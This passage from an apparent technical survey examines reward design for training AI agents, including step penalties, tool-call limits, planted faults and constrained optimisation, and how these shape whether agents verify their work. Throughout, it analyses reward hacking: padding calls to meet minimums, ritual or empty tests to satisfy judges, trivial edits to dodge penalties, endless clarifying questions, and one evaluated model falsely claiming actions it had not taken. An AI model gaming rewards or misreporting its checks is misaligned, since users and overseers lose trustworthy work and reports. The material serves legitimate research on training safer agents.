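The third condition compares what the agent achieves with and without the action. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tried two simpler rewards for search agents. When they rewarded only the answer, almost every rollout included a search by step 50, and eventually about half of all searches came after the agent already had enough evidence. With a fixed penalty on searches, accuracy was lower, and training collapsed around step 250 as searching fell sharply.

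A fixed rule about which questions need a search would also go out of date. The share that the agent could answer from memory rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. SAAS therefore tests this again during training. It runs one group of rollouts with search switched off and another with search available, and sorts each question by the results:

- If at least two rollouts without search are right, every search carries a penalty.
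- If none of them is right but some rollout with search is, only searches beyond N_min carry a penalty, where N_min is the fewest searches in any correct rollout from the group with search.
- Otherwise, searches are free.

The penalty applies only to completely correct answers, and only after a first stage in which the agent learns to search without any penalty.

A three-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 45.8% accuracy over seven benchmarks with 1.13 searches per question, compared with 41.2% and 1.47 searches for Search-R1. Without the penalty-free first stage, accuracy fell to 40.9% and searches fell to 0.95 per question. Accuracy was 42.8% when the untrained model made the classification and it never changed.

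Tang and colleagues also measured waste more directly than most, by counting searches made after the agent had enough evidence. These made up 6.3% of searches for a larger agent, compared with 18.9% for Search-R1. However, like the outcome-efficiency metric for reasoning models, this measure counts a search that confirms an answer as waste.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, also run some rollouts without tools, at least two out of every 16. They multiply each rollout's reward by

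h + (1 − h) × e^(−(c − c_min))

where h is the share of rollouts that failed, c is the number of tool calls, and c_min is the fewest calls in any correct rollout. The penalty therefore almost vanishes on questions the agent usually gets wrong. On easy questions it is severe. If 90% of rollouts are right and one of them used no tools, a single call reduces the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.43. The call is then worth making only if it more than doubles the chance of success, which is impossible if the agent already succeeds more than 43% of the time without it.

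On questions that need outside knowledge, a seven-billion-parameter agent trained this way averaged 51.6% F1 with 2.08 tool calls per question, compared with 46.8% and 2.87 calls for one trained with ordinary GRPO. On mathematics, it was also more accurate (63.5% compared with 60.2%), but it didn't make fewer calls (0.99 per problem compared with 0.96). Even on grade-school word problems, it made about one call each and solved 92.0%, although the untrained model solved 90.2% without tools. The tool-free rollouts had a prompt forbidding tools, so the agent may have learned to do without them only when told to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems and that judging tool overuse requires a set that runs from easy to hard.

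Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, add a reward for searches that matter. Two small predictors read the model's internal activations. One estimates b, the chance that the model can answer the question from memory. The other estimates u, the chance that the answer would change if the retrieved text disappeared. The rewards for correct answers are

- after searching: 1 + λ × u × (1 − b), minus η if there was more than one search
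- without searching: 1 + α × b

where λ, η and α set the sizes of the bonuses and the penalty. Take λ = 0.5, η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, chosen here for illustration. On a question the model probably can't answer (b = 0.1), a search that supplies the answer (u = 0.9) brings the reward to 1.41, while a lucky guess earns 1.02. A second search reduces the 1.41 to 1.31, which still beats guessing. If the model probably knows the answer (b = 0.8), the search earns 1.09 and answering directly earns 1.16.

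On Natural Questions, the three-billion-parameter agent answered 45.3% of questions exactly right, with an average of 2.09 searches per question. In the same setup, Search-R1 answered 35.2% exactly right and averaged 3.28 searches. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the fact that had supplied the answer, to test whether the agent would change its response. The agent kept its original answer in 3.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for Search-R1.

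The bonus for using evidence increases the number of searches, while the penalty for repeated searches reduces it. On questions that need several facts, the agent made 2.81 searches per question with the full method. Without the bonus, it made 1.99, and its answers depended much less on what it had found. Without the penalty, it made 3.58, and accuracy fell from 36.8% to 33.8%. A bonus for useful searches can therefore offset some of the pressure to skip them.

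The predictors need frequent refitting, which Cheng and colleagues did every 25 updates. When they froze the predictors instead, the estimate of which questions the model could answer from memory was no better than chance by checkpoint 150.

### The lucky skip

Suppose an agent gives the same correct answer in two rollouts. In the first it checks the answer, and in the second it skips the check and happens to be right. Most of these methods give the second rollout a higher score.

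| Method | When the rollout that checked scores at least as high |
|---|---|
| Verma's gate | The grounding reward exceeds the penalty for the extra search |
| Yuan and colleagues' lazy penalty | The check fits within the tolerance, or accuracy has recently fallen |
| Li and colleagues' mastery condition | Another rollout failed, or the one that checked is no longer than the median |
| ARLCP | Its extra reflection words cross a threshold, and the new weights offset the added penalty |
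| SAAS | Exactly one rollout with search switched off was right |
| Chen and colleagues' tool penalty | Never, if the check takes an extra tool call |
| Search-G1 | The model probably didn't know the answer, and the search supplied it |

Only Verma's gate, Search-G1 and ARLCP can give a rollout that checked a higher reward than one that didn't. ARLCP does so by accident, because passing 40 or 80 reflection words shifts weight from the length penalty to the reflection penalty. If f is 0.8 for length and 0.4 for reflection, going from 40 reflection words to 41 cuts the total penalty from 0.14 to about 0.12. The other methods at best reward the two rollouts equally, which neither encourages nor discourages checking.

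Search-G1 avoids this problem only when a search supplies the answer. If an agent already has the right answer and searches to confirm it, deleting the retrieved text changes nothing, so the search's u is close to 0 and it earns almost no bonus. Most checks in coding are also confirmations. An agent runs its tests after writing a repair, and when they pass, it leaves the repair unchanged.

Giving a lucky skip a higher score can be acceptable, because other rollouts that skip the check will fail. If those failures reduce the reward enough, training will still favour checking on average. The break-even formula and a plain per-step penalty both rely on this. Two features of these methods upset the balance between lucky skips and failures.

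A single lucky rollout can change the penalty for all the others, as in OTC-PO. In SAAS, a rollout that could search but guesses correctly without searching sets N_min to 0. In Chen and colleagues' method, each group has two tool-free rollouts, so if the agent guesses right one time in ten, 19% of groups will contain at least one such success. SAAS reduces this risk by requiring two successes without search before it penalizes every search. When Tang and colleagues required only one, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 43.1%.

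A mastery condition applies the penalty only in groups where every rollout succeeded. These groups contain no rollouts that skipped a check and failed, so nothing offsets the advantage of those that skipped one and succeeded by luck. Group normalization can then magnify small differences in the penalty. Under Li and colleagues' formula, the longest correct response loses its whole reward even if it is barely longer than the median.

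### A hazard that seldom appears

The mastery and need conditions use past success to estimate whether a check is necessary. This works for a fact that the model either knows or doesn't, but works badly for a check that prevents an occasional failure.

Suppose a developer applied the rule from SAAS to tests instead of searches, and the coding agent would fail half the time if it didn't run its tests. With testing switched off, there is a 96.5% chance that at least two of eight rollouts would succeed, in which case the rule would penalize every test. It would classify the tests as necessary only if all eight rollouts failed, which happens 0.4% of the time. Two correct answers out of eight may well show that a model knows a piece of trivia, but two successful repairs out of eight could equally come from an agent that fails three times in four.

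Rarer hazards are even harder to detect. Suppose an agent deletes old records and can first look up which database it is connected to. In one attempt out of 1,000, at random, it is connected to the wrong one. There is a 99.2% chance that eight rollouts without the lookup will all succeed. In that case, a mastery condition would treat the task as solved and penalize the longer rollouts, including those that did the lookup. A developer would need about 3,000 rollouts without the lookup to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

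The hazard might instead be limited to particular tasks, so that one task in 1,000 always starts with the wrong connection. Every rollout that skips the lookup then fails on that task, so a need condition correctly removes the lookup penalty there. But the agent can't tell that task from the other 999 until it has looked. At a penalty of 0.01 per lookup, always looking loses 9.99 in reward over the harmless tasks and gains 1 on the dangerous one, so the agent learns not to look. If deleting the wrong records does as much harm as 1,000 successful tasks do good, the benefit of always looking is about 100 times the total penalty.

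Search-G1 may have an advantage here because its predictor uses the model's internal state before the first search and doesn't depend on the results for that one question. If dangerous tasks share a visible feature, such as the name of a live server, a similar predictor could be trained to detect it, but it would first need examples. Cheng and colleagues fit theirs on 300 questions, and a pool of that size has only a 26% chance of containing a one-in-1,000 case.

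All of this assumes that the training environment reproduces the harm caused by skipping the lookup. If the simulator leaves that harm out, rollouts without the lookup never fail, and the estimated need for the lookup is zero.

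## Pricing checks differently from waste

Training systems record every tool call, so a developer can base the reward on the action itself, such as whether the agent opened a file before changing it, repeated a test, or quit after two calls. The developer then doesn't have to infer from past success whether a check was necessary, and the rule still applies to a lookup that finds nothing wrong in 999 of 1,000 attempts. However, an agent can satisfy the rule by performing the action without learning anything from it.

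### Minimum effort

Some developers penalize agents that do too little. Poolside, the company behind the two Laguna coding models, scores each rollout by going through four conditions in order and stopping at the first one that applies. As *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes them, the rewards are

- −0.1, if the rollout contains a malformed tool call
- −0.1, if the agent exits before making a minimum number of tool calls
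- 0, if it runs out of time or steps
- otherwise 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing

Poolside wanted the minimum number of tool calls to keep agents from quitting before verification. But the reward function checks the minimum before it checks whether the repair succeeded, so a correct repair that took too few calls also gets −0.1. Suppose the minimum is ten, and the agent finds, corrects and tests a misspelled variable in four calls. Six more calls of any kind, such as listing the same directory six times, would raise its reward from −0.1 to 1.

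A minimum number of calls can still help if steps also carry a penalty. Normally the agent chooses between running a test and submitting at once, and each step of the test lowers its reward. Below the minimum, it has to make more calls anyway, so the test is better than filler if it has any chance of leading to a successful repair. But this only affects calls made before the agent reaches the minimum. The untested Django rollouts took 25 steps, so they would pass a minimum of ten long before the agent had anything to test. A minimum of 30 would be high enough to affect them, but it would also require 26 pointless calls for the misspelled variable.

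Tai and colleagues trained the research agent Long-MDR with a deduction of 0.10 for stopping after fewer than three tool calls, but they applied it only to failed rollouts, so quick correct answers were not penalized. The deduction therefore gives the agent no incentive to make unnecessary tool calls when it is confident in an answer, but a lucky guess made without searching also keeps its full reward.

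Tai and colleagues also weaken the deduction by raising any negative total to zero, so a completely wrong answer earns 0 with or without it. An agent that gives up immediately gets the same reward as one that fails after 40 searches. The deduction matters only for partly right answers, which a language model grades on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer graded 0.4 earns 0.3 if the agent stopped after two searches, and a third search on any subject restores the 0.1.

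### Penalties for recognizable waste

A developer can also penalize only actions that look wasteful. Long-MDR loses 0.10 if it repeats a search, even when its answer is correct. The rule covers exact copies and queries whose word overlap is high. Overlap is the number of distinct words two queries share divided by the number of distinct words in both together.

A rule based on shared words can penalize a useful check and miss a duplicate search. "Acme chief executive salary 2024" and the same query for 2025 share four of six distinct words, an overlap of 0.67, but they are searches for different facts, and comparing neighbouring years is a sensible way to check a suspicious figure. "Who runs Acme and what do they earn" is almost the same search as the first query but shares only one word with it, an overlap of 0.08. The deduction also doesn't grow with repetition, so an agent that has repeated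 one search loses nothing more by repeating twenty.

Malformed calls are easier to recognize. In addition to the rewards above, Poolside applies a penalty of 0.05 only to the tokens of steps in which the tool call led to an error, so a mistyped command doesn't penalize the tests that came before it. As with the per-turn penalties of Ruan and colleagues, the developer has to distinguish such mistakes from tests that fail because the code has a bug.

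### Free lookups, expensive changes

A wrong lookup wastes a little time, but a wrong change can do damage. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) penalizes the two differently. The researchers built a simulated shop with 10,000 products, in which a language model plays a customer with a hidden shopping list. They ran eight openly available models through 160 conversations each. They used the penalties only to score agents, not to train them, so the results don't show how an agent would respond to such a reward in training.

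With each message, the simulated customer also predicts which tool calls the agent should make next. The agent's score for the turn is the number of expected calls it made, divided by the number expected plus a penalty for extra calls. A language model first excuses any extra call that it considers justified, and the rest have these prices:

| Kind of call | Free extras per turn | Penalty for each further call |
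|---|---|---|
| Viewing the cart, product details or stock | 3 | 0.1, then 0.2, 0.3 and so on |
| Trying a coupon | 2 | 0.25, then 0.5, 0.75 and so on |
| Searching the catalogue or requesting recommendations | 1 | 0.5, then 0.75, 1.0 and so on |
| Adding to or removing from the cart | 0 | 1.0 each |

Suppose the customer asks for one item and the agent adds it to the cart. If the agent also makes four needless lookups, it scores 1/1.1, or 0.91. If it instead makes one needless change to the cart, it scores 1/2, or 0.5.

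A flat penalty per call would mislead a developer here, because Qwen3-30B made the fewest calls, 15.4 per conversation, but also had the lowest rate of exactly correct carts. It ran out of turns in 63% of conversations, and it claimed more often than any other model to have done things it hadn't. Qwen3.5-35B made 44.1 calls per conversation and most often found everything the customer wanted, but it also bought things the customer didn't want. In one conversation it put 28 different products in the cart for a list of 15, including nine units of a product the customer wanted only one of. A penalty on cart changes addresses this fault directly, whereas a penalty on lookups would only make the agent search less.

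A coding agent's actions are harder to sort because the same shell program can print a file or overwrite it, and a test can delete a database table. A developer could compare snapshots of the files and databases before and after each command, and treat commands that changed nothing as lookups.

Exempting every lookup from the penalty would also exempt a lot of waste, such as the repeated code reading that Hu and colleagues recorded. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde have a separate measure that suits this problem, which counts a call as redundant if it repeats an earlier call in the same turn and nothing has changed in between. For example, viewing the cart twice in a row is redundant, but viewing it again after adding an item is not.

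### Credit for careful habits

An exemption removes the penalty for a check but gives the agent no new reason to run one. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* adds a small reward for good debugging behaviour. During training, the model compares pairs of its own attempts at the same task that got the same test result. It sees each attempt's actions and outputs, a reference solution and a few counts, but not the attempt's reasoning. The counts include repeated actions, commands run after the last edit, and edits to files the agent hadn't viewed first. The instructions describe repeated actions and edits to unviewed files as usually negative.

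The comparisons raise or lower an attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so a failed attempt never outscores a successful one. In the main experiments they covered only failed attempts. Without them, every failure would earn 0, and training would learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. An attempt that skips a check and succeeds anyway is therefore still not penalized, and the eight successful Django rollouts would all earn the same reward. Comparing successes as well didn't help: the share of tasks solved was 33.1% instead of 33.2%.

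The paper is unusual in counting checks directly, over 1,500 attempts by each agent.

| Measure | Trained on success only | With the behaviour reward |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed a relevant file before the first edit | 73.3% | 74.8% |
| Ran a test after editing | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Tests per attempt | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Duplicate command rate | 20.9% | 20.8% |

Every measure moved very slightly in the intended direction. The differences in the first two rows are no larger than the standard error expected for samples of this size, about 1.6 points. Success rose more, by two to three points, and random rewards of the same size produced no gain. The judgments therefore seem to have been useful, but more frequent checking probably explains little of the improvement.

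The left-hand column may matter more than the difference. The agent there trained with a limit of 40 steps but no step penalty, and it still tested its changes in only about 30% of attempts. In the rest, it skipped testing even though a test usually would not have lowered its reward, so exempting tests from a penalty would have changed little.

Rewarding an agent for looking careful can encourage ritual testing, where the agent runs a check for the score rather than the result. *Lean4AgenticRL* (October 2026) warns that an agent may rerun the same test to satisfy a judge. The count of commands after the last edit is easy to inflate, because any harmless command raises it. Counting repeated actions discourages exact copies, but an agent can vary the command. A judge that shares the agent's weights also changes during training. Its agreement with a stronger outside model declined somewhat late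 in training, although it remained substantial.

*Lean4AgenticRL* uses penalty-only rules to keep agents from running extra tests to raise their reward. The rules deduct reward for bad behaviour but never add any for good behaviour, so an agent can at best avoid a deduction by testing.

### Penalties paired with credit

An agent trained only on penalties for breaking rules can avoid them all by doing nothing. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested this by training agents on penalties with no reward for success, and task success fell to zero in every run. Even with a success reward, agents are under some pressure to do nothing when every rollout in a group fails, because the rollouts' rewards then differ only in their penalties.

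Li and Shi's method keeps the success reward and adds a fixed program that inspects every action. The program penalizes the tokens of an action that breaks a rule and credits those of an action that fulfils an obligation. The rules include verifying a precondition before acting, reading something before changing it, and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Breaking them doesn't make the task fail in training, so a reward for success alone gives the agent no reason to follow them. The same is true of checks that prevent harm the simulator omits.

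In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained only on success solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with the penalties and credits completed nearly every attempt without a violation, and their success rate stayed high. Two of the three rules require a check, so the results come close to measuring checks directly, but they combine those two rules with the third, which forbids repeated requests.

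Removing both the credit and a few scripted demonstrations of correct behaviour made training unreliable. The demonstrations matter because credit can reinforce a check only if the agent sometimes runs it.

In a second experiment, agents worked on command-line tasks in real software environments. Harmful commands fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive ones rose from about four to about 13, so the agent hadn't become passive. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it. This difference is within the variation between runs, and success rates this low can't show whether the rules would reduce success on tasks the agent can normally do. Li and Shi directed the project by voice while Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the paper, so independent replication is especially desirable.

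They also warn against rewarding general habits such as reading before writing. Once an agent has mastered a task, it tends to over-optimize these habits, and its performance stops improving. For their constraint rules, they suggest fading out both penalties and credits once the agent complies consistently. That is risky if a step penalty remains. Suppose running a test incurs 0.05 in step penalties and adds 0.04 to the chance of success. With a credit of 0.02, running the test comes out ahead by 0.01. When the developer removes the credit, skipping the test earns more reward again.

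### Rewarding a correct forecast

Another way to discourage pointless checks is to ask the agent what it expects a check to show. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent to write down, before every action, whether it expects the check to pass and the command to run cleanly, and whether it trusts that prediction.

They call a step "epistemic" only if it runs a check that a program can score, such as a test or a script that reproduces the bug. All other steps are "pragmatic", so opening a file falls into the same class as editing it, although the names suggest a division between seeking information and changing things. A developer who wanted to exempt information-gathering from a penalty couldn't use this division as it stands.

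When a check gives a clear pass or fail, a correct forecast that the agent trusted earns α, a wrong one loses γ, and declining to trust the forecast loses a small amount κ. Ge and colleagues set

γ = α × q / (1 − q)

where q is a target accuracy. With α = 0.05 and q = 0.8, chosen here for illustration, γ is 0.20. Trusting a forecast then has a positive expected reward only if it is right more than 80% of the time.

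The full method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 57.2%, 6.2 points above a matched model trained without forecasts. Forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning. These figures don't show whether the agent ran more or fewer checks.

On its own, the reward for forecasts favours the wrong tests. If κ is 0.02, an agent that runs a test with no idea whether it will pass does best by declining to trust its forecast, which loses 0.02. Trusting the forecast would lose 0.075 on average. A test that is certain to pass earns 0.05, although its result can't change what the agent does next. Rerunning a passing test on unchanged code would earn 0.05 each time.

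The reward for completing the task works against ritual testing, and the way Ge and colleagues calculate credit may too. They compare each step with steps from other rollouts that made the same forecast, so predictable tests should bring less advantage once every rollout contains them. The rise in success suggests that ritual testing didn't take over, but a count of distinct and repeated tests would show whether it increased.

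### Questions instead of edits

An agent can also check something by asking the user, and this too can become a way to collect reward. Cursor's Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward included no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Many such questions are useful, because a short question can prevent a wrong edit when a request is ambiguous. But asking was safe even when the request was clear. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1 and a question earns 0. An agent with a 40% chance of making a good edit should ask, since editing has an expected reward of −0.2. If the answer raises that chance to 90%, it should then edit. But if the task is hard and the chance stays at 40%, asking again is still better than editing, no matter how many questions the agent has already asked.

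A flat penalty on questions would also discourage the useful first question. The developer could instead penalize only questions that the user has already answered. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde measure these in their shopping conversations, using a language model as the judge. The developer would also need to reward an agent less for never attempting the work than for making a reasonable attempt. Otherwise, the agent could keep asking new questions.

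### A free first test

These ideas can be combined in a reward for the Django bug:

R = S − 0.01k

S is 1 for a successful repair and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of test runs that repeat an earlier one with no edit in between, so the first test after an edit is not penalized.

The five-step test from the break-even example now has no penalty, so its gain of 0.04 makes it worthwhile. It is still worthwhile when the agent is wrong only one time in fifty and the gain falls to 0.008. If none of the eight successful Django rollouts repeated a test, they all receive a reward of exactly 1, and group normalization has no difference to amplify. The agent that ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing its repair loses 0.38.

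Repeats and edits are hard to define. If the scoring program compares the text of commands, the agent can make an old test look new by adding a harmless option. Comparing the tests that ran prevents this. It also penalizes the agent that kept rerunning a test because it had filtered out the error message, but that agent could have saved the full output once and searched the file. The developer would have to exempt tests known to be unreliable, since repeating those provides new evidence.

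Edits are harder to handle. If any edit exempts the next test from the penalty, the agent can add a blank line and rerun any test. To prevent this, the developer might count only edits that change how the program behaves. But in the earlier attempt where a shell command at step 40 silently failed to change a function, a test at step 41 could have revealed the failure. Under the stricter rule, that test would count as a repeat because the code hadn't changed. The shopping evaluation's definition of a redundant call would have the same problem.

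A better rule is probably to let the agent run the next test without penalty after any attempted edit, and to deduct 0.01 for an edit that turns out to have no effect. An agent that adds a blank line and reruns a test then loses as much reward as one that reruns it without an edit. A failed edit followed by a useful test also loses 0.01, but the deduction is for the edit, so the agent can't reduce it by skipping the test. Installing a package or restarting a database should count as an edit too, because either can change a test's result.

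None of these tricks can raise the reward above 1, because the formula never adds reward for a test. At worst, they leave some waste unpenalized. But if the formula added 0.02 for each first test after an edit, fifty rounds of trivial edits and tests would earn as much as a successful repair, less any deductions for the edits. The student project described earlier gave a bonus of this size under the same condition, among others, and its controllers ended up testing repeatedly without submitting.

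Giving the credit only once per rollout, for a test after the last edit, removes the incentive to loop. The agent could still write a test that always passes, so the training system could also run the agent's test on the original code. A test that reproduces the bug fails there and passes after the repair, while an empty test passes both times. A good regression test also passes both times, because it checks that working features still work. The developer could give credit for tests that expose the bug and allow regression tests without a penalty or credit.

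Group normalization amplifies a credit just as it amplifies a penalty. If all eight rollouts succeed and six receive the 0.02 credit, those six have an advantage of +0.58 and the other two have −1.73. These advantages are the same even if the six tests that earned the credit are empty. A developer who rewards checks therefore has as much reason to avoid dividing by the standard deviation as one who penalizes steps.

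Removing the penalty for a check is still not enough when the simulator omits the harm the check prevents. An agent about to delete old records can then look up which database it is connected to without losing reward, but it gains none either. A rule like those of Li and Shi would penalize any deletion without a preceding lookup. The agent could satisfy the rule by running the lookup and ignoring the answer, and if the connection is correct in every training task, it earns the same reward as if it had read the answer carefully. To distinguish the two behaviors, the developer needs some tasks in which the connection is wrong.

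## Setting the charge and testing that checks survive

Tasks with a wrong connection can also show whether a step penalty has made an agent careless. Developers need this evidence because the break-even formula gives only a first estimate of a safe penalty. For the five-step test in the Django example, the formula puts the limit at 0.008 per step when repairs are wrong one time in ten, but only 0.0016 when they are wrong one time in fifty. A fixed penalty will therefore probably be wrong for part of training.

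### Letting the penalty adjust

In constrained training, the developer decides what must not get worse and lets the penalty adjust to protect it. For an agent, the aim could be to minimize the average number of steps n, subject to two floors:

success rate s ≥ s_min, and share of planted faults caught f ≥ f_min

A standard technique turns this into a reward with adjustable weights, called Lagrange multipliers:

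R = μ_s × S + μ_f × F − n

S is 1 if the rollout succeeds, and F is 1 if it catches a planted fault. After each batch, training updates the weights with a step size η:

- μ_s ← max(0, μ_s + η(s_min − s))
- μ_f ← max(0, μ_f + η(f_min − f))

When the success rate falls below its floor, μ_s rises and each step counts less relative to success. When μ_s is 100, the penalty is equivalent to 0.01 per step with a success reward of 1. If μ_s rises to 125, the equivalent penalty falls to 0.008. When the agent misses too many faults, μ_f rises and the reward for catching one increases.

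Published methods for reasoning models use only the first floor. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, adjust the penalty per token, λ, directly:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(accuracy − reference accuracy))

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, using its initial accuracy of 62% as the reference. The penalty rose at first, then fell to zero by about step 100. Responses shrank from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, and accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. With a fixed penalty, length and accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps. The initial penalty of 0.001 per token was extreme, because by the printed formula a 5,000-token response loses five times the reward for a correct answer. The model probably avoided collapse because the penalty reached zero soon enough.

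The step size η matters too. When Su and Cardie made it ten times smaller, the penalty eased too slowly and the model collapsed. When they made it ten times larger, a ten-point drop in accuracy in one batch was enough to remove the whole initial penalty. Accuracy on batches of 64 questions varies by several points by chance, so the penalty jumped up and down. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), which limits costs such as excessive compensation to customers, reduces such swings by responding to both the current and the accumulated violation.

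Accuracy drops should be measured against a fixed reference. The method in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* reduces its length penalty by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over the last 100 steps, and otherwise raises it by 2%. A model that loses 1.9 points every 100 steps would never trigger the reduction, even though it would lose 19 points over 1,000 steps.

An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore set a minimum accuracy for each question. They lower a question's token limit if at least 80% of the previous answers to it were correct, and otherwise restore the full 16,000 tokens. Average length over five benchmarks fell from 10,280 tokens to 3,537, and accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. Their main comparison doesn't include the same training with a constant limit,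 so some of the accuracy gain may come from extra practice in mathematics. The equivalent for an agent would be a separate minimum accuracy for each kind of planted fault.

Other methods reverse the constraint and maximize success within a limit on effort. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) raises the penalty when the average response exceeds a token budget and lowers it when the average is below. It penalizes only responses that exceed the budget, and it caps the penalty so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. On four mathematics benchmarks, one model's answers shrank from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%.

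*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that see their remaining budget of tokens, tool calls or steps at every turn. In two of the eleven training objectives it compares, the penalty for exceeding a budget grows with how often the agent exceeds it. One of these also penalizes the size of the excess, and its results were on average the closest to those of the best method at each budget. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains agents to search a graph of facts, sets separate multipliers for graph edges, latency and tokens.

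Capping an agent's effort puts its checks at greater risk than requiring a minimum success rate. If harder tasks require more checking, the agent exceeds its budget more often, and the penalty rises when it should fall. Lamb and colleagues measure success within the budget and how often agents stay within it, but neither measure shows whether an agent still checks its work.

When every rollout in a group succeeds, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty, so reducing the penalty has no effect in that group. Subtracting the group mean without dividing, as Lamb and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

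A minimum success rate also can't protect a check that rarely finds anything. If one repair in fifty is wrong, skipping the Django test lowers success by 0.8 percentage points, and measuring success with a standard error half that size takes about 1,200 rollouts. The second minimum, on faults caught, is therefore necessary, but it works only if the agent encounters faults to catch.

### Planted faults

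A planted fault is an error that the developer deliberately puts into a task and that the agent finds only by checking. Three kinds test different habits:

- **A file that differs from its description.** The documentation says that a function returns a price in euros, but the code returns cents. The agent has to open the file.
- **A tool that reports false success.** An edit command prints a confirmation but leaves the file unchanged. The agent has to reread the file.
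- **A test that fails only after the edit.** The existing tests pass at the start, but the obvious repair breaks one of them. The agent has to run the tests again after its last change.

If developers plant faults in training tasks, missing a fault has to lower the reward, or the agent gains nothing by checking. Every rollout in a group should also contain the same fault, so that checking a faulty task isn't compared with skipping the check on a clean one.

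By the break-even formula, if a check carries a penalty of 0.05 and reveals 80% of faults, and the agent repairs half of the faults it finds, checking raises expected reward only when more than 12.5% of tasks contain a fault. If the agent repaired every fault it found, that threshold would fall to 6.25%.

Group normalization can considerably raise the fault rate needed to stop training from favouring rollouts that skip the check. Suppose a perfect check carries a penalty of 0.05 and six of eight rollouts run it. The two that skip it have an advantage of +1.73 on a clean task, where all eight succeed, and −1.73 on a faulty task, where only those two fail. The required fault rate is therefore 50%. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the two advantages are +0.0375 and −0.7125, and the required rate is 5%, as the break-even formula predicts.

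Planting too many faults teaches the agent to check needlessly. If 30% of training tasks contain a fault, the first check adds 0.12 to the expected reward, and the agent learns to run it every time. If only 1% of real tasks contain one, the same check adds 0.004 in deployment but still carries a penalty of 0.05. The agent's users would wait through many useless tests.

However, the fault rate in training sometimes has to exceed the real one, to make up for harm that the reward omits. Let p be the real fault rate and H the harm from acting on a fault in deployment. If a revealed fault does no harm, the check has the same value in training and deployment when the planted rate is

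q = p × (1 + H / (r × V))

where r is the chance of repair and V the reward for success, as before. With p = 1%, r = 0.5 and V = 1, a harm of 10 gives a planted rate of 21%, so the check is worth its cost. With no extra harm, q is 1% and the agent should skip it.

A developer can vary the rate of planted faults by task, with more when the agent is about to change a live database and fewer when it is writing a throwaway script. If the rate is the same everywhere, the agent has no way to learn where caution matters. The faults also need to vary, because an agent can learn to look for one familiar kind. The developer can keep some kinds out of training and use them to test whether the habit of checking carries over.

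### What the measurements miss

Developers can look for lost checks in four ways, each with its own blind spots.

| Measurement | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads before edits | How often the agent opens a file before changing it | Whether the agent used what it read, and any rereading after the edit |
| Tests after the last edit | How often the agent tests its final version | Empty tests and failures that the agent ignores |
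| Planted faults caught | How often the agent avoids a known error | Faults unlike the planted ones, and needless checks on clean tasks |
| Replays without a check | Whether removing a result changes the outcome | Errors too rare to appear in the replays |

A developer can compute the first two measures from the recorded tool calls alone, and so can track them throughout training. But these measures also give credit for checks the agent runs only as a routine, and they can drop for a good reason, such as when the agent stops repeating tests unnecessarily.

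A planted fault should count as caught only if the agent repairs it, works around it or declines to act. Mentioning the fault and carrying on isn't enough. Developers also need to count checks and false alarms on clean tasks, because an agent that treats every file as suspect would otherwise get a perfect score.

In a replay, the developer restores a rollout to the moment before a check, withholds the check's result and lets the agent finish. The developer then compares the success rate with that of replays that include the result. The agent must not be able to run the same check again, or the check will look useless.

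Replaying rollouts without a check's result undervalues checks that catch rare errors. If a test reveals an error in one rollout out of 100, removing its result changes nothing in the other 99. A developer needs about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance of including even one where the test matters. Penalizing every check that made no difference in a replay would therefore penalize the test almost every time it ran. Planting a fault just before the check avoids this problem, because comparing replays with and without the result then shows how often the check leads to a repair. This comparison doesn't show how common the fault is in real work.

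A reviewer can also judge whether the agent was honest about its checks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, gives a language model criteria for scoring a coding agent's behaviour from 0 to 4. On proactive verification, an agent that runs its scripts and verifies the results scores 4, one that leaves automatable checks to the user scores 1, and one that verifies nothing and leaves the user to sort it out scores 0. Separate criteria cover whether the agent tested the important cases and whether its claims about testing were true. The instructions advise against heavy deductions when an agent makes a reasonable attempt and states clearly what it did and didn't verify.

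The Qwen Team lists proactive verification under inefficiency, together with unnecessary tool calls and repeated failures. This makes sense because users lose time when they have to find an agent's mistakes themselves. But a combined score can hide a drop in verification. If the tool efficiency score rises from 2 to 4 while the verification score falls from 4 to 2, the average doesn't change. In a comparison of two training methods, the inefficiency score on unsolved tasks improved by 34.5%, but that figure doesn't show whether the agent verified more or just repeated itself less. A developer studying step penalties should report the verification score separately.

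The reviewer can skip checks just as the agent can. The Qwen Team found that a model judging whole software projects often read the code without running anything, and so approved programs that didn't work. With revised instructions, which included a requirement to test each project from end to end, the model picked the best of several projects in 67.4% of cases, up from 57.9%. Adding still more rules lowered the figure to 59.6%.

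### Six memories and two checks

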